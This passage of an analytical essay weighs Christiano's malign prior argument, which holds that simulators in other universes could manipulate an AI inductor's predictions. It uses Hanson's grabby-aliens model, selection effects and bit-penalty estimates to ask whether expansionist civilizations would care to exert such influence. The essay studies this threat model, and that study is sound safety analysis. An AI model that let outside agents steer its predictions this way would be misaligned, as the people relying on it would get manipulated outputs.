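The opposite view doesn't require most civilizations to expand. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) modelled "grabby" civilizations in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. By definition, these expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. They never begin inside a region that another one already holds.

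The model starts from the puzzle of why we appeared so early. If life has to pass n very unlikely steps to reach our level, the chance that it has done so by time T grows as T^n. With six steps, doubling the available time makes success 64 times as likely. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so nearly all advanced life should appear long after us. Hanson and his co-authors estimate the share at more than 99 percent, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. To explain our early arrival, they propose that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that finds it empty must appear before then.

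The model has three parameters.

| Parameter | Evidence for it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power n in the chance that a grabby civilization appears | Timing of events in the history of life on Earth | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| Rate at which grabby civilizations appear | Our own date, treated as typical of the dates when they appear | Known to within a factor of about two |
| Speed of expansion | No alien regions visible in our sky | More than half the speed of light |

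Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

The model also explains the empty sky, which Ćirković counts as evidence against empires. If we ignore the expansion of space, light from a civilization that begins a billion light-years away takes a billion years to reach us. If its frontier moves at half the speed of light, we could see it coming for a billion years before it arrived. At 90 percent of the speed of light, we would have only about 110 million years. A civilization that fast has already occupied most of the places from which people could see it, so people in unoccupied places will usually see nothing.

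Quiet civilizations may be much more common than grabby ones, though the model doesn't give the ratio. But there would have to be more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one before we should expect even one other civilization to have existed in our galaxy so far.

Suppose that one civilization in 10,000 becomes grabby and ends up with a million average galaxies, each containing 100 million stars, while the other 9,999 keep one star each. The expander then has 10^14 stars, and all the others together have about one ten-billionth as many. Expanders would therefore own almost all the stars even though very few civilizations expand.

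### The selection reply

These figures suggest an answer to the objection that the argument projects human motives onto aliens. Christiano's argument is about whoever controls a universe when it is very old, because they decide what its output channels contain. If civilizations differ at all in how readily they expand, the most expansionist will end up with most of the territory, even if they are unusual, so we don't have to know what a typical alien wants.

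The winners also need not feel anything like human ambition. Hanson and his co-authors expect expansion because species, cultures and organizations on Earth have tended to spread into new territory whenever they could. Where the territory helps them reproduce, selection favours whatever behaviour leads to colonization, and "individual motives are mostly irrelevant". Such selection needs only things that copy themselves with variations and compete for limited space. A cellular automaton could provide all of that, and it also has a speed limit, since an influence can cross only a fixed number of cells per tick.

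Selection can also remove most of the penalty for rarity. If one civilization in 10,000 expands and each acts only on its own territory, a program that reads from a random civilization's territory incurs a 13-bit penalty to find an expander. But if a universe produces a million civilizations, about 100 expand and take nearly all the places a program could read from, so the penalty almost vanishes. If a universe produces only 1,000, the chance that any of them expands is about 10 percent, and the penalty is 3.4 bits.

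Ćirković could reply that natural selection may stop working in a postbiological civilization, or that efficient city-states might work together to contain an empire before it grows, a possibility he takes from Parkinson. Containment would have to succeed almost everywhere, because a single empire that escaped could fill a large region. But if large-scale expansion is physically unsustainable, selection would not favor civilizations that attempt it.

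### Would the winners care about inductors?

The selection reply explains why expanders would control the output channels, but not why they would use them. A civilization gains a competitive advantage from resources that it can use to gain more. Influence over another universe brings nothing back, so pursuing it gives a civilization no advantage over its neighbours.

An interest in influencing inductors could even be a handicap. Suppose two groups of settlers start with equal shares of the territory and grow by reinvesting what they have. One puts everything into new settlements, while the other spends 1 percent on inductors in every round. After 1,000 rounds, the second group is about 1/23,000 the size of the first. Its share of the territory has fallen from one half to about 1/23,000, a drop of roughly 13.5 bits.

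A civilization that cares about other universes can avoid this by devoting no resources to them until there is no territory left to win. It then competes as well as any other civilization, and selection neither favors nor disfavors its interest in other universes. If one in 1,000 expanding civilizations starts with that interest, about one in 1,000 winners will have it, and the simulators' penalty is still 10 bits.

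The case for a link is stronger if the same goals lead to both kinds of behaviour. A civilization that wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs, has a reason both to expand and to care about other universes. Suppose one civilization in 1,000 has goals like this, and half of those expand, while only one in 1,000 of the others do. A third of the expanders would then have such goals, and the penalty would be 1.6 bits instead of 10.

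The strength of this link depends on why other civilizations expand. Those that simply want more settlers have as much reason to spread as those that want universal happiness, but they have no reason to influence an inductor. If selection favours expansion whatever the motive, as Hanson and his co-authors suggest, then we can infer little about a civilization's motives from its expansion.

Selection might also operate across universes, if simulators use each universe they take over to influence inductors in other universes. That would favour an interest in influencing other universes, which local competition does not select for, but the effect may be tiny. If the programs for the conquered universes are each 30 bits longer than the program for the simulators' own, a million conquests add only about 0.1 percent to the simulators' weight.

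It also doesn't help that an inductor discards universes whose inhabitants write nothing useful, because this increases the weight of the intended model and the simulators by the same proportion.

### Goals, expansion and concern for other universes

The argument combines three claims: some aliens pursue goals, some expand, and some care about inductors in other universes.

The objection that we project human traits onto aliens only slightly weakens the claim that they pursue goals. The argument requires beings that bring about some outcomes rather than others, and these could be a hive mind or a population of programs with nothing like human feelings. Xu expects such beings to exist because evolution, as a fairly simple mathematical regularity, should appear in many universes. People could test this without relying on human psychology, by running many simple sets of rules and checking whether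 anything evolves that keeps reaching the same result even when the experimenters put obstacles in its way.

The claim that aliens expand is more vulnerable to this objection, since much of the intuition behind it comes from human colonial history. Selection gives it independent support, and astronomers can look for evidence, although they may learn little from an empty sky. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread quietly, which would make the lack of a visible frontier weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. It recommends searching for artifacts and faint signs of technology, and cites a proposal by Davies and Wagner to look for alien artifacts in images of the Moon. Hanson and his co-authors also allow for changes too subtle for us to have noticed, and suggest looking for large circular borders in the sky. Any of these discoveries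 would show only what happens in our universe, and simulators might live under very different physics, where travel is easier or impossible.

The objection most weakens the claim that aliens care about inductors elsewhere, because we have little besides human introspection to suggest how common such concern is. But the weakness of that evidence doesn't show that the concern is rare. Suppose we know so little that every penalty for incomplete participation from 0 to 40 bits seems equally likely. Simulators who would lead by 30 bits with full participation then still have a three in four chance of winning. If they would lead by only 10 bits, their chance is one in four.

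Telescopes are unlikely to narrow that range. A civilization in our universe might leave traces of the project, such as experiments at energies that never occur naturally, but it could run them for ordinary scientific reasons. Evidence from human societies would be more useful if people with very different traditions, after long reflection, came to care about places they could never visit or observe, though it would still come from a single species. Simulated societies with other bodies and other physics would be a better test, provided their builders hadn't programmed in that concern.

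We could also expect aliens to care about other universes, without assuming that they resemble us, if there were a philosophical argument for doing so that any intelligent being would accept. However, Wyeth suspects in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* that caring about other universes is a mistake.
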